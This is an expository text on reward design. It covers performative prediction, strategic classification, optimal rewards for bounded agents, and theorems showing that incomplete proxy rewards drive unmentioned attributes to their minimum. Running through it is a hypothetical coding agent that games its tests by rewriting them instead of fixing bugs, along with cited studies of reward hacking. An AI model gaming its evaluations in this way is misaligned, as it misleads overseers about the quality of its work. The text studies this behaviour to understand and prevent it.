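Anticipating the response can also lead to a stronger one. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a coin's chance of landing heads moves towards the prediction. With suitable numbers, repeated refitting settles on predicting 75 percent for a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time. The best prediction is 83 percent, which raises the actual chance to only 77 percent. It is overconfident but has a lower average squared error because it makes the coin more predictable.

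### When refitting settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a single stable point if agents respond mildly enough. Let ε measure how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, γ the curvature of the loss as the model changes, and β how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data change. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so refitting converges whenever ε is less than γ/β. They also prove that the stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimum, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data.

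An optimal agent often violates the first condition, because its behaviour jumps. In another example by Perdomo and colleagues, a designer predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½, and 1 if it is lower. A designer who keeps refitting will alternate forever between predicting 1 and 0, with a squared error of 1 each time. Predicting ½ would give an error of only ¼, but the outcome would then be 0, so the designer would immediately want to change the prediction to 0. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps are common when decisions depend on a threshold. The coding agent's switches at λ = 1, 2 and 7 are such jumps, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence there.

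Even steady convergence doesn't guarantee a good result. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that the only stable point can be the worst possible choice. Suppose the designer chooses a number θ between −10 and 10, the data respond with z = 0.75θ, and the loss is ½θ² − θz. For fixed data, the best choice is θ = z, so each refit shrinks θ to three quarters of its previous value, and θ converges to 0. But once the data respond, the loss is ½θ² − 0.75θ², or −¼θ², which is highest at 0 and reaches its minimum of −25 at −10 and 10. The bound on the distance between the stable point and the optimum is too loose to help here.

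### Anticipating applicants

A designer who wants to anticipate how agents will respond needs a model of their behavior. Research on *strategic classification* builds such models for people who alter their data to pass a test. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books do better. If the school admits pupils on this basis, parents can buy books and leave them unread in the attic.

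In strategic classification, a Jury publishes a rule for accepting applicants, and a Contestant then alters the application if acceptance is worth more than the change costs. The Jury wants to judge applicants by their original data. Perdomo and colleagues show that this is a special case of performative prediction, and that the Jury's best rule is both the Stackelberg solution and the performative optimum.

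The Jury can sometimes defeat gaming by raising the threshold. Suppose the school wants families who own more than 100 books, and a place is worth just enough for a family to buy up to 99 more. With a threshold of 100, any family that already owns one book can qualify. With a threshold of 200, only families who own more than 100 books will find it worth qualifying, so the school admits exactly the ones it wants, although a family with 120 books still has to buy 80 more. This works because every family faces the same price. If some could buy books much more cheaply than others, the school could no longer tell which families had owned more than 100, just as differences in gaming ability obscure quality in the score example.

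Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of how hard it would be for spammers to change their messages. Their classifier outperformed a standard one even when the model had substantial errors and there was only a little gaming. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, found a similar result in a large field experiment in Kenya, where rules that accounted for the difficulty of manipulation outperformed standard machine learning rules.

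Later work has kept this approach, and *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) describes minimizing the loss at the agent's best response as the most common method. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) explains that this method is easiest for a linear classifier when the cost of a change is the distance moved, because a formula then gives the agent's response and the two-level problem becomes an ordinary optimization problem. Other classifiers need a separate routine to compute the response. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that finding the overall optimum is intractable in general.

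### The case for patching

Patching needs no model of the agent, because the designer can observe how the agent responds. The designer can also check whether a rule is stable using only the data it produces, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing what every other rule would produce. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reports that researchers can now compute stable points without any assumptions about how the data respond, while methods for finding optimal ones remain scarce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that under certain assumptions a stable point approximates the optimum well.

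Each round can also reveal an exploit that nobody had thought of. In some simulations, Liu and colleagues took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Their trained model rediscovered an average of 61 percent of these loopholes per system. In the drug-patent system, the first two fixes matched a 2003 law and a 2013 court ruling, in the order they happened. Later fixes resembled reforms that legislators have proposed but not passed. A regulator could run this kind of search before a rule takes effect.

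Repeated correction also helps when the reward is learned from human judgements. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies language models trained against a model of human preferences, which researchers refit with fresh feedback each round. The language models tended to exploit the preference model's errors less from round to round, though the gains diminished.

In machine learning, designers can often go through rounds of trial and revision before an agent does any real work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes systems in which a language model proposes several rewards, trains an agent on each, keeps the best and revises it. In one run, eight candidate rewards for teaching a robot to press a button produced success rates from 0 to 89 percent. This is closer to anticipation than to patching, since the system judges each reward by the behaviour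 it causes. The coding agent's designer could do the same by trying λ at 1.5, 3 and 8 in a sandbox. The results would be −8, 6 and 0, so the designer would choose 3 without putting the faulty software into use.

The quality of the method's results depends on the score it uses to compare agents. In tests with simulated humanoid robots meant to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies achieved more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both of whom helped write the paper, but they found robots flailing wildly. The gains also shrank over successive rounds, probably because later revisions mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms.

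Designers can also use patching to collect the data that anticipation needs. Miller and colleagues propose estimating how the data respond to different models, then choosing the model that would be best if the estimate were right. In the score example, the metric has a variance of 1 when its weight is 0, and 2 when its weight is 1. A designer who knows the form of the response, and that gaming ability is unrelated to quality, can work out from these two variances how strongly agents game the metric. The designer can then set the weight directly to 0.59, which refitting would never settle on. A wrong assumption about the response would lead to a wrong weight.

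This shortcut depends on the response following a regular pattern, which the coding agent's jumps from one exploit to another don't provide.

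## Optimal rewards for limited agents

So far, the designer has mostly assumed that the agent finds its best response. A bounded agent may plan only a few steps ahead, see too little of its surroundings or run out of time to learn. It may then serve the designer badly even if its reward is exactly the designer's true utility, and the designer can do better by rewarding something else.

Suppose the coding agent's designer could use true utility as the reward. The exploits would earn −5 and −8, so the agent would avoid them. But suppose honest work has two stages. Diagnosing the bug uses computing time worth 1 point, and fixing it brings 7 points and ends the job, for a total of 6. The agent has time for ten stages, can repeat the diagnosis freely, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Diagnosing earns −1 and doing nothing earns 0, so it does nothing for all ten stages.

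A bonus for each diagnosis can overcome this short-sightedness:

| Bonus per diagnosis | What the agent does | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Nothing | 0 |
| 1 to 8 | Diagnoses once, then fixes the bug | 6 |
| Above 8 | Diagnoses ten times | −10 |

With a bonus above 8, another diagnosis always earns more than the fix, so the agent never fixes the bug. An agent that could plan all ten stages would need no bonus. A bonus of 2 would do harm, because the agent would earn most by diagnosing nine times and then fixing the bug, which leaves the designer with −2.

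### Evaluation and guidance

Reinforcement learning normally uses the same reward to evaluate the agent's behaviour for the designer and to guide the agent while it plans or learns. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) separates these two functions. For example, the designer of a chess program evaluates it by how often it wins. But as in NetHack, a reward only for winning gives the program little to learn from, so the designer might also reward it for capturing the opposing queen. The designer values these captures only because rewarding them may help the program win.

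In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, stated the choice of a guiding reward as an optimization problem. Their designer was evolution. Monkeys will work on mechanical puzzles for hours without food or any other payment, and the researchers wanted to explain how evolution could have made such activities rewarding in themselves. Reproductive fitness takes the place of true utility. The problem is:

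*Choose r from R to maximize the average of U(h), where h is the history that agent A produces when it uses the reward r in an environment drawn from P.*

A is a particular agent, including its learning method and all its settings. P is a probability distribution over the environments it might face, and a history is everything the agent observes and does in its lifetime. The solution is the *optimal reward* for that agent.

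In Singh and colleagues' version of the two-level problem described earlier, the designer evaluates each reward by what the agent A actually does, even if that is suboptimal, rather than by A's best response. The designer also no longer needs an optimistic or pessimistic assumption about ties, because the description of A includes how it breaks them.

If R includes the designer's own objective, the optimal reward does at least as well as that objective on average across environments. Let r_U be the reward that gives the agent true utility as it arises, so that the agent's total over a lifetime equals U(h). The optimal reward has the highest average true utility of any reward in R, so r_U cannot beat it. This holds for any agent, but the optimal reward may still do worse than r_U in some environments. The result also requires the designer to find the true maximum. A designer who tests each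 reward in only a few trial runs can mistake a reward that scored well by chance for a good one.

The choice of R also matters. Sorg points out that a reward can completely determine behaviour if it gives 0 for the action a policy prescribes and −1 for every other action. Even an agent that looks only one step ahead will then follow that policy. If R contained every possible reward, solving the problem could amount to specifying the agent's whole behaviour by hand, which rewards are supposed to make unnecessary. In practice, researchers build R from a few measurable features and search for the best weights.

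### The Boxes experiment

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated animal in a 6×6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners, which allows six layouts. The layout stays fixed during the agent's lifetime but varies between lifetimes. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent must eat during that step before the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. True utility is the number of times the agent eats.

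The agent uses *Q-learning*, a method that keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Its reward could depend on whether it had just eaten and on the state of the two boxes. The researchers tried about 54,000 such rewards and averaged the results over 200 sampled environments. These are the winners when food was available throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps:

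| Situation | Best reward found | Best reward based only on eating |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

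The best reward function rewards the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating, although opening a box has no value to the designer. With it, the agent learns to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both. With the best reward function based only on eating, the agent mostly waits beside one box until the box closes. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the walk between boxes usually takes fewer, so running back and forth yields more food. Q-learning would eventually find an optimal policy for the eating-only reward too, so the agent's main limitation here is its short life.

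In a second version, the lifetime was 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The best reward then gave −0.01 to a hungry agent with a half-open box and −0.05 to a hungry agent otherwise. Opening a box was still the best thing a hungry agent could do, though it no longer earned a positive reward. The agent therefore spent the first half learning to reach and open the boxes, and it could eat as soon as food appeared.

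Agents using some of the other rewards kept both boxes open even more often than agents using the best one, but they ate less because they didn't take the time to eat after opening a box. The coding agent makes the same mistake when its bonus for diagnosis exceeds 8.

The small negative numbers in the right-hand column also encourage the agent to explore. Its estimates start close to 0, so if an ordinary hungry step gives a reward slightly below that, actions it has tried look worse than actions it hasn't. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so it wouldn't change how an unlimited agent behaves. It probably mattered a good deal for this agent, though. The best reward function overall did much better than the best one that gives exactly 0 for hunger, and Singh and colleagues suspect that this is because a reward of 0 cannot encourage exploration in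 this way.

### Penalizing what the designer values

An optimal reward can even reverse the designer's preferences. Sorg demonstrates this with an agent that can eat worms in one corner of a grid or fish in another. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Worms are easy to eat because the agent only has to find them and stay there. To eat a fish, it must carry a worm across the grid without eating it on the way, which takes the Q-learning agent about 12,000 steps to learn. Sorg searched for the best reward for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

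For lifetimes shorter than 12,000 steps, the best reward function gives a small reward for worms and none for fish. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn to fish but too little time afterwards to benefit from it. The best reward function therefore rewards worms generously and penalizes fish heavily, even though the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. From 26,000 steps onwards, it rewards fish and penalizes worms, so that the agent doesn't eat its bait.

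Sorg compared these rewards with the designer's own values, shifted up or down by whatever constant worked best. The optimal reward did better at every lifetime, although the difference was small up to 25,000 steps. It made fishing worthwhile for lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, while the designer's own values did so only from 40,000. The switch from worms to fishing also depends on the agent's settings. An agent that takes more random actions is more likely to eat its bait by accident, so the optimal reward keeps it on worms even at somewhat longer lifetimes.

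This goes further than the better-known practice of *reward shaping*, which adds bonuses to speed up learning. Badly chosen bonuses can mislead an agent. Sorg mentions a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for riding towards a goal and rode in circles unless it was also penalized for riding away. Later researchers found a form of bonus that prevents this because it provably leaves the best policy unchanged. But a bounded agent may never reach the best policy, and Sorg finds cases where even the best such bonus does worse than the optimal reward.

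### Matching the reward to the limitation

Different limitations call for different rewards. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) describes a simulated bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The designer measures success by the number of worms eaten. The bird learns a model of the grid and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. Planning 8 steps ahead is always enough to reach a worm. A bird that plans fewer steps sometimes finds no worm within its planning range, and if it is rewarded only for eating worms, it then moves at random.

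The researchers let the bird's internal reward, the one built in to guide it, combine two features. One is eating, and the other is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. This value is 0 if the bird took the action one step ago, 0.5 if two steps ago and 0.99 if a hundred steps ago, so it encourages the bird to search places it hasn't visited recently.

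They found the best weights for each planning depth and tested them in 200 trials of 200,000 steps. At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so no reward can affect its behaviour. At depth 8 or more, the designer's own reward already produced optimal behaviour. At depths in between, the searching bonus helped greatly, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

In the next experiment, the bird could plan ahead without limit, but it could see a worm only when standing on the same square and could not remember where it had already looked. The scores per step come from Sorg and colleagues, and the totals are calculated from those scores.

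| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, designer's reward | 0.0000086 | About 2 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Bounded, best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded, remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 | About 23,000 |

The bird that pursued the designer's goal directly did far worse than one that moved at random. It tended to get stuck exploring the same location because it couldn't tell from its observations that it had just looked there. The designer cares only about eating, but the best internal reward gave the searching bonus almost seven times as much weight as eating. The bonus had to be that large to outweigh the bird's mistaken predictions that food was nearby.

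In another experiment, the best reward included a penalty that makes sense only because of the agent's limitation. The most direct route to the food runs through a dark room with two squares that the agent cannot tell apart, so its model of movement there is wrong. With the designer's reward, it keeps entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other, and eats 0.0138 worms per step. The best reward penalizes the agent for visiting places where its recent predictions have been wrong. With this reward, the agent learns to take the longer route around the room and eats 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoids the room.

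The designer does not object to the dark room, and Sorg expects an unbounded agent would walk through it. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Sorg cites, explain the common human fear of snakes in a similar way. People are bad at telling dangerous snakes from harmless ones, and finding out by experience can be fatal, so evolution has made many people afraid of snakes in general.

A penalty on wrong predictions might make a new agent avoid the experience it needs, because it predicts everything badly at first. The researchers therefore added a small bonus for rarely tried actions, which fades as the agent tries them. They then searched for the best weights again in a different grid, where a fan blows the agent away from the food. One set of rounded weights, used in both grids, worked almost as well as the weights tuned for each grid. In the grid with the fan, the rounded weights scored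 0.0801, compared with 0.0335 for the designer's reward.

Sorg and colleagues designed most of these small worlds to expose one limitation at a time, so the results show that a different reward can help a great deal, but they don't show how often it will. They also tried an established test problem in which an agent swings up a two-jointed arm. The agent got the arm up sooner when rewarded for the height of the tip than when given the designer's reward, except when its estimates were at the coarsest level of detail.

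### Where the benefit disappears

To describe the general pattern, Sorg and colleagues compare six agents. They score all six by the designer's own objective, whatever reward guides them.

| | Settings fixed in advance | Best settings within the designer's limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's own reward | A | B | C |
| Best reward in R | D | E | F |

Moving right or down in the table never lowers the score, because the designer chooses from a larger set. F is therefore at least as good as every other agent. The gap between B and C is the score lost to the agent's limits when the designer uses the standard reward. The paper's main conjecture is that E is often strictly better than B, so a well-chosen reward recovers part of that loss.

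A further conjecture is that this benefit vanishes as the agent's limits do. The paper states this as no difference between E and F, but that must be a slip. In the experiment with the unseen worms, the bounded bird with the best internal reward (E) scored 0.0745 and the unbounded one (F) scored 0.1153. The paper's argument is that an unbounded agent can maximize the designer's own reward perfectly, which applies to C and F, the two unbounded agents. Sorg's dissertation confirms this reading. It removes the left-hand column, relabels the remaining agents and states that the two unbounded agents perform equally well.

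The conjecture has a short proof. "Without limits" means the designer can choose any rule for turning histories into actions. C already uses the rule with the highest true utility, so F cannot do better. Bratman, Singh and colleagues state the same result in *Strong Mitigation* (2012) for an agent with unlimited capability in its environment.

In the planning experiment, however, the benefit was zero at depth 0, rose at intermediate depths and fell back to zero at depth 8, so it did not shrink steadily as the limit was relaxed. Sorg expects a similar pattern for other limitations, because a very weak agent cannot use a better reward and a very strong one doesn't need it.

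### The cost of finding a better reward

These comparisons leave out the computing time needed to search for a reward. Testing 54,000 rewards in 200 environments each takes 10.8 million simulated lifetimes, and a designer might do better to use that time on a more capable agent.

Bratman and colleagues therefore distinguish two claims. *Weak mitigation* means that some reward serves the designer better than the designer's own. *Strong mitigation* means that the designer still gains when the search for that reward uses part of the agent's computing budget. To test strong mitigation, they built agents that spend part of their time improving their own reward while they work.

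In a small foraging grid, planning less deeply to leave time for learning the reward gave the designer better results only when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, it was better to use all of it for planning, and planning 11 steps ahead was enough for optimal behaviour under the designer's reward.

The method also worked in Othello, a board game with about 10²⁸ positions. At the same planning settings, an agent that learned its reward could need nearly twice as long per move, but with equal time per move it won more often than an agent that didn't. All the games were against one fixed opponent, so the learned rewards may partly reflect that opponent's weaknesses. In a simulated taxi task, a similar method helped when the agent started with a correct model of its environment but performed poorly when the agent had to learn one. The researchers suspect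 that the reward learning failed because the agent was itself changing.

The computation needed to search for a reward matters less if the designer can reuse the reward. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to produce the reward, using a gradient method instead of trying every candidate. Each simulated agent started with a random policy and learned only from the network's rewards. The researchers then adjusted the network to increase the *true* reward that agents collected over their whole lifetimes.

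In one of their tasks, a goal stays hidden in the same place in a set of rooms for 200 attempts, then moves for the next agent. A good reward should lead the agent to places it hasn't visited until it finds the goal, then straight back to the goal on every later attempt. The network can produce such a reward only if it takes earlier attempts into account, so the researchers gave it the agent's full history.

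Zheng and colleagues report that their learned rewards also worked for other kinds of agents and in environments with changed dynamics, where policies copied from earlier agents did not transfer well. They explain that a reward specifies what to achieve and leaves the new agent to learn how. This makes a transferred reward slower to affect behaviour than a copied policy, which acts immediately. The worm-and-fish experiment suggests some caution about reusing rewards, because the optimal reward there depended on how long the agent lived and how often it acted at random. A transferred reward may be useful without being optimal for its new agent, and it can do harm, as the bonus for diagnosis does when the coding agent learns to plan ahead.

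Recent systems also reduce the computation needed for the search by choosing better candidate rewards. Singh and colleagues took their candidates from a fixed grid of numbers, while the language models in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* can use a description of the task. This is how the button-pressing robot got a good reward from only eight candidates.

### What the designer has to know

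Every method of searching for a reward needs a correct score for the behaviour that each candidate produces. Sorg acknowledges that designers often don't fully understand their own preferences. The designer of a self-driving car might reward it for arriving and penalize it for crashing, and then find that it drives on the shoulder. Sorg nevertheless assumes that designers know what they want, and Bratman and colleagues also take the designer's objective as given.

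That assumption is safe when the designer wants a simulated bird to eat worms, but it fails in more realistic tasks. For example, a search that relied on the benchmark would favour rewards that made the simulated humanoid robots described earlier move unnaturally.

Having consistent preferences is not enough to make them easy to write as a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when a goal can take that form, including when the goal belongs to a designer and someone else does the acting. They start with preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories. Four standard conditions from decision theory guarantee that some utility function represents these preferences:

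- The designer can compare any two gambles.
- The comparisons never run in a circle.
- Mixing the same third option into two gambles doesn't change which is better.
- Between a better and a worse option, some gamble on the two is exactly as good as any option in the middle.

These conditions are enough to define U(h). To turn U into a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth condition, which is roughly that putting the same step before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor between 0 and 1.

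Many ordinary goals violate the fifth condition. Suppose a household robot should feed the goldfish exactly once, and nothing it observes shows whether it has already done so. Feeding once is worth 1, and feeding twice is worth 0. A reward that depends only on the latest step must give 1 for each feeding. Discounting can reduce the value of the second feeding to zero but can't make it negative, so feeding twice always scores at least as high as feeding once.

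The designer can solve this by giving the reward a memory, which Singh and colleagues allow. But if R contains only memoryless rewards, it doesn't contain r_U, so the optimal reward is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the designer's objective.

A more serious failure occurs when the designer's score omits something that matters. If the coding agent's designer scores behaviour by the number of tests passed, rewriting the tests scores higher than honest work. The search for an optimal reward will then select whichever reward most reliably gets a limited agent to rewrite them.

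## Fixed objectives that leave out part of the utility

A designer who doesn't score something valuable will probably also leave it out of the agent's reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study what a capable agent does to the missing part if nobody changes its objective. They prove that an agent that settles on a final state reduces the missing part to its lowest possible level, and identify when the damage can become arbitrarily large.

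### The model

In their model, the world has L *attributes*, all of which the designer values, and a state s specifies the amount of each. True utility U(s) rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The model represents anything the designer dislikes by its absence, so one attribute of a coding agent's work might be the absence of tampering.

Resources are limited. A function C(s) measures how much of them a state uses, relative to what is available, and it also rises with every attribute. The agent can reach only states where C(s) ≤ 0, so once it has used all the resources, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute i also has a lower bound bᵢ.

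The designer can describe only J of the L attributes, where J is less than L. The proxy reward increases with each of these J attributes and does not depend on the rest, called the *unmentioned attributes*. The agent changes the world gradually and brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest feasible value. These are the only assumptions about the agent's route, so the results hold for any optimization method that satisfies them. Because the designer cannot describe every attribute, R in the two-level problem described earlier contains only incomplete rewards, and the question is whether any of them has an acceptable best response.

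### Unmentioned attributes fall to their minimum

Theorem 1 states that if the process settles on some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. If one were still above its bound, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. This would increase the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the proxy includes only these two.

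In the following version, the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below 0. If attributes could be negative, the squares would no longer work as a measure of resource use, because lowering an attribute from −1 to −2 would use up resources. The starting state and the route are invented, and the numbers are calculated from the formulas.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True utility |
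|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | √46, or 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility first rises to 20, the highest value of any feasible state, and then falls to 14.1, below its starting value. The last step increases the proxy by only 0.14 but lowers true utility by 1.86. A designer who monitors only the proxy sees steady improvement.

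The starting state determines whether the designer ends up worse off. If all four attributes start at 1, true utility rises from 4 to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving unmentioned attributes to their minimum may not be suboptimal, because the minimum could be acceptable.

### When the harm has no limit

The lower bound of 0 prevents true utility from falling below 14.1 in this example. Theorem 2 describes what can happen when lower bounds are much lower. It requires that, for every number u, the states that satisfy the resource limit and have a true utility of at least u form a *compact* set, ignoring the lower bounds. A compact set includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity, so if the world keeps changing in any one direction, either the resources run out or true utility drops below u. Under some further technical assumptions, the condition holds if every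 attribute has diminishing returns relative to the resources it uses.

By the theorem, this condition holds if and only if, for every utility level u, every incomplete proxy and every unmentioned attribute k, optimizing the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or less if the lower bound of k is low enough.

The proof that compactness leads to harm has three main steps:

- Take all the feasible states with a true utility of at least u. Because this set is compact, the proxy reaches a maximum within it at some state s*. (If the set is empty, true utility is below u everywhere and there is nothing to prove.)
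- Attribute k also has a lowest value within the set. If its lower bound is below that value, the agent can start from s*, lower k a little and raise a mentioned attribute. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy reward than s*.
- The highest feasible proxy reward is therefore higher than anything in the set. As the agent approaches it, the agent has to leave the set, and true utility falls below u.

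Conversely, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the condition fails, there is an incomplete proxy that the agent can keep improving while true utility repeatedly returns to an acceptable level. The philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). Two attributes, x and y, can sum to at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. The agent lowers x to its minimum, but each unit of x it gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. With lower bounds of 0, the agent reaches y = 5 and a true utility of 10, the best possible. If x could fall to −100, true utility would rise to 110. This depends on the designer choosing the right proxy, though. If the proxy were x and y could fall to −100, true utility would end at −95.

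Compactness alone doesn't guarantee harm either. In another example from Neth, true utility is x + y and the proxy is x. Neither attribute can fall below 0, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, so the set of feasible states is compact. The agent ends with y at 0 and x at about 4.25. A designer who starts with 2 of each therefore gains slightly, as true utility rises from 4 to about 4.25, while one who starts with 3 of each loses about 1.75. The final true utility would be about 3.29 if y could fall to −1, and about −95.7 if y could fall to −100.

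"Arbitrarily bad" therefore describes what happens across a series of worlds with lower and lower bounds. In any single world with fixed bounds, true utility can't fall below its value when every attribute is at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list a low enough bound as one of the theorem's two key criteria, but an earlier supplement to the paper, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), lists only compactness. Both versions also claim that, whichever attributes the designer picks, the outcome will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit", which is true only if the lower bounds allow it.

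### Why one more penalty may not be enough

Suppose the recommender's designer notices that diversity is collapsing and subtracts one point for each unit by which diversity falls short of 10. The proxy now includes three attributes. The agent raises each of them to 5.77 and lets well-being fall to 0, for a true utility of 17.3. This is better than the 14.1 reached without the penalty but slightly below the 17.6 before optimization began.

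The penalized reward is still a fixed incomplete objective, so both theorems still apply. Making the penalty stronger doesn't protect well-being, because the agent only shifts resources among the three attributes that the proxy includes. With a penalty of ten points per unit, diversity rises to 9.9 while revenue and engagement fall to 0.99 each. True utility is then 11.9, lower than with no penalty.

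In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) expect the cycle of patches and new exploits described earlier to get worse as agents gain more tools. In their model, each tool and each interacting pair of tools adds at least one dimension of quality. If every pair interacts, 10 tools produce at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools produce at least 5,050. A team that builds five checks per tool could cover at most 50 of the 55 dimensions with 10 tools, and at most 500 of the 5,050 with 100 tools.

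The share of quality that the designer can check shrinks towards zero if evaluation effort grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang also claim that the harm grows without bound, but their argument is weaker. It relies on an earlier result that incomplete evaluation always causes some loss. That result doesn't show that the loss grows as coverage falls, and many of the added dimensions might matter very little.

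### How much depends on the assumptions

With a penalty of 3 per edit, the coding agent from the first section does honest work, even though its reward counts only passed tests and edits, not the quality of the software. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which doesn't apply here because the agent has only four possible actions and cannot give up a little quality to earn a few more points.

Suppose the agent could also do honest work without checking unusual inputs, and this saved enough time to pass one more test. It would skip the checks, and make the next such trade too. Limited options can therefore protect the designer, but a more capable agent will usually have more of them.

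The model also assumes that all attributes draw on the same resources. Revenue and engagement might instead compete for screen space, while diversity and well-being depend on human moderators' time, with each pair having its own limit of 50 on the sum of its squares. Starting from 2, 2, 5 and 5, the agent can raise the first two to 5 each without taking anything from the others, which increases true utility from 14 to 20. But the proxy has the same value whether or not the agent preserves diversity and well-being, so a pessimistic designer would have to expect both to fall to 0, leaving a true utility of 10.

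Neth points out that Theorem 1 requires only the *proxy* to rise with each mentioned attribute, so it would still hold if the designer could have too much of something. Theorem 2 places a stronger condition on true utility, which excludes any utility with a floor. If u is below the floor, every feasible state has a utility of at least u, even when some attribute is extremely low. The set of feasible states with utility at least u is then unbounded, which the condition rules out.

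Neth considers this unreasonable, because a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He takes the example with 2ˣ + 2ʸ and passes x + y through an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1. This doesn't change the ranking of states, so the best state still has about 3.32 of each attribute. The agent also still drives y to 0, but the theorem no longer applies. Utilities without limits also cause well-known problems for decisions under uncertainty, which is another reason to want a theory that covers utilities with a lower limit.

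He argues that two other conditions explain proxy failure better. The first concerns the feasible states where true utility is highest. Theorem 1 already implies that if each of these states has some attribute above its minimum that the proxy leaves out, an agent that settles will fall short of the best outcome. In the recommender, the only best state has all four attributes at 5, so an agent that settles will fall short if the proxy leaves out any of them. The designer may still end up no worse off than at the start.

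Both theorems concern the long run and do not establish how quickly the harm occurs. A recommender that stopped when the proxy reached 10 would give the designer the best possible result.

### Attributes that count for too little

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent is connected to the designer's true utility only through the proxy. Wang and Huang assume instead that training gives the agent some of the designer's priorities. Their agent divides a limited amount of effort among dimensions of quality and maximizes a weighted average of the evaluator's score and the designer's true objective. It therefore gives some weight to dimensions the evaluator doesn't score, but less than the designer would. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into these dimensions than the designer would want, and that the overall result is worse than the best possible one.

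The recommender fits this model if the effort spent on each attribute equals the square of the attribute's value and the total effort is 100. The next table, again calculated from the formulas, shows where the agent ends up when diversity and well-being count for less than revenue and engagement.

| Weight on diversity and well-being, relative to the other two | Diversity and well-being, each | True utility |
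|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 19.0 |
| 0.295 | 2 | 17.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 15.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

A designer who uses half the correct weight loses only 5 percent of the best possible utility and still gains from using the system. The designer ends up worse off than at the start only if the weight falls below about 0.295. Even if reward hacking is structurally inevitable, as Wang and Huang say, some of the losses may be small.

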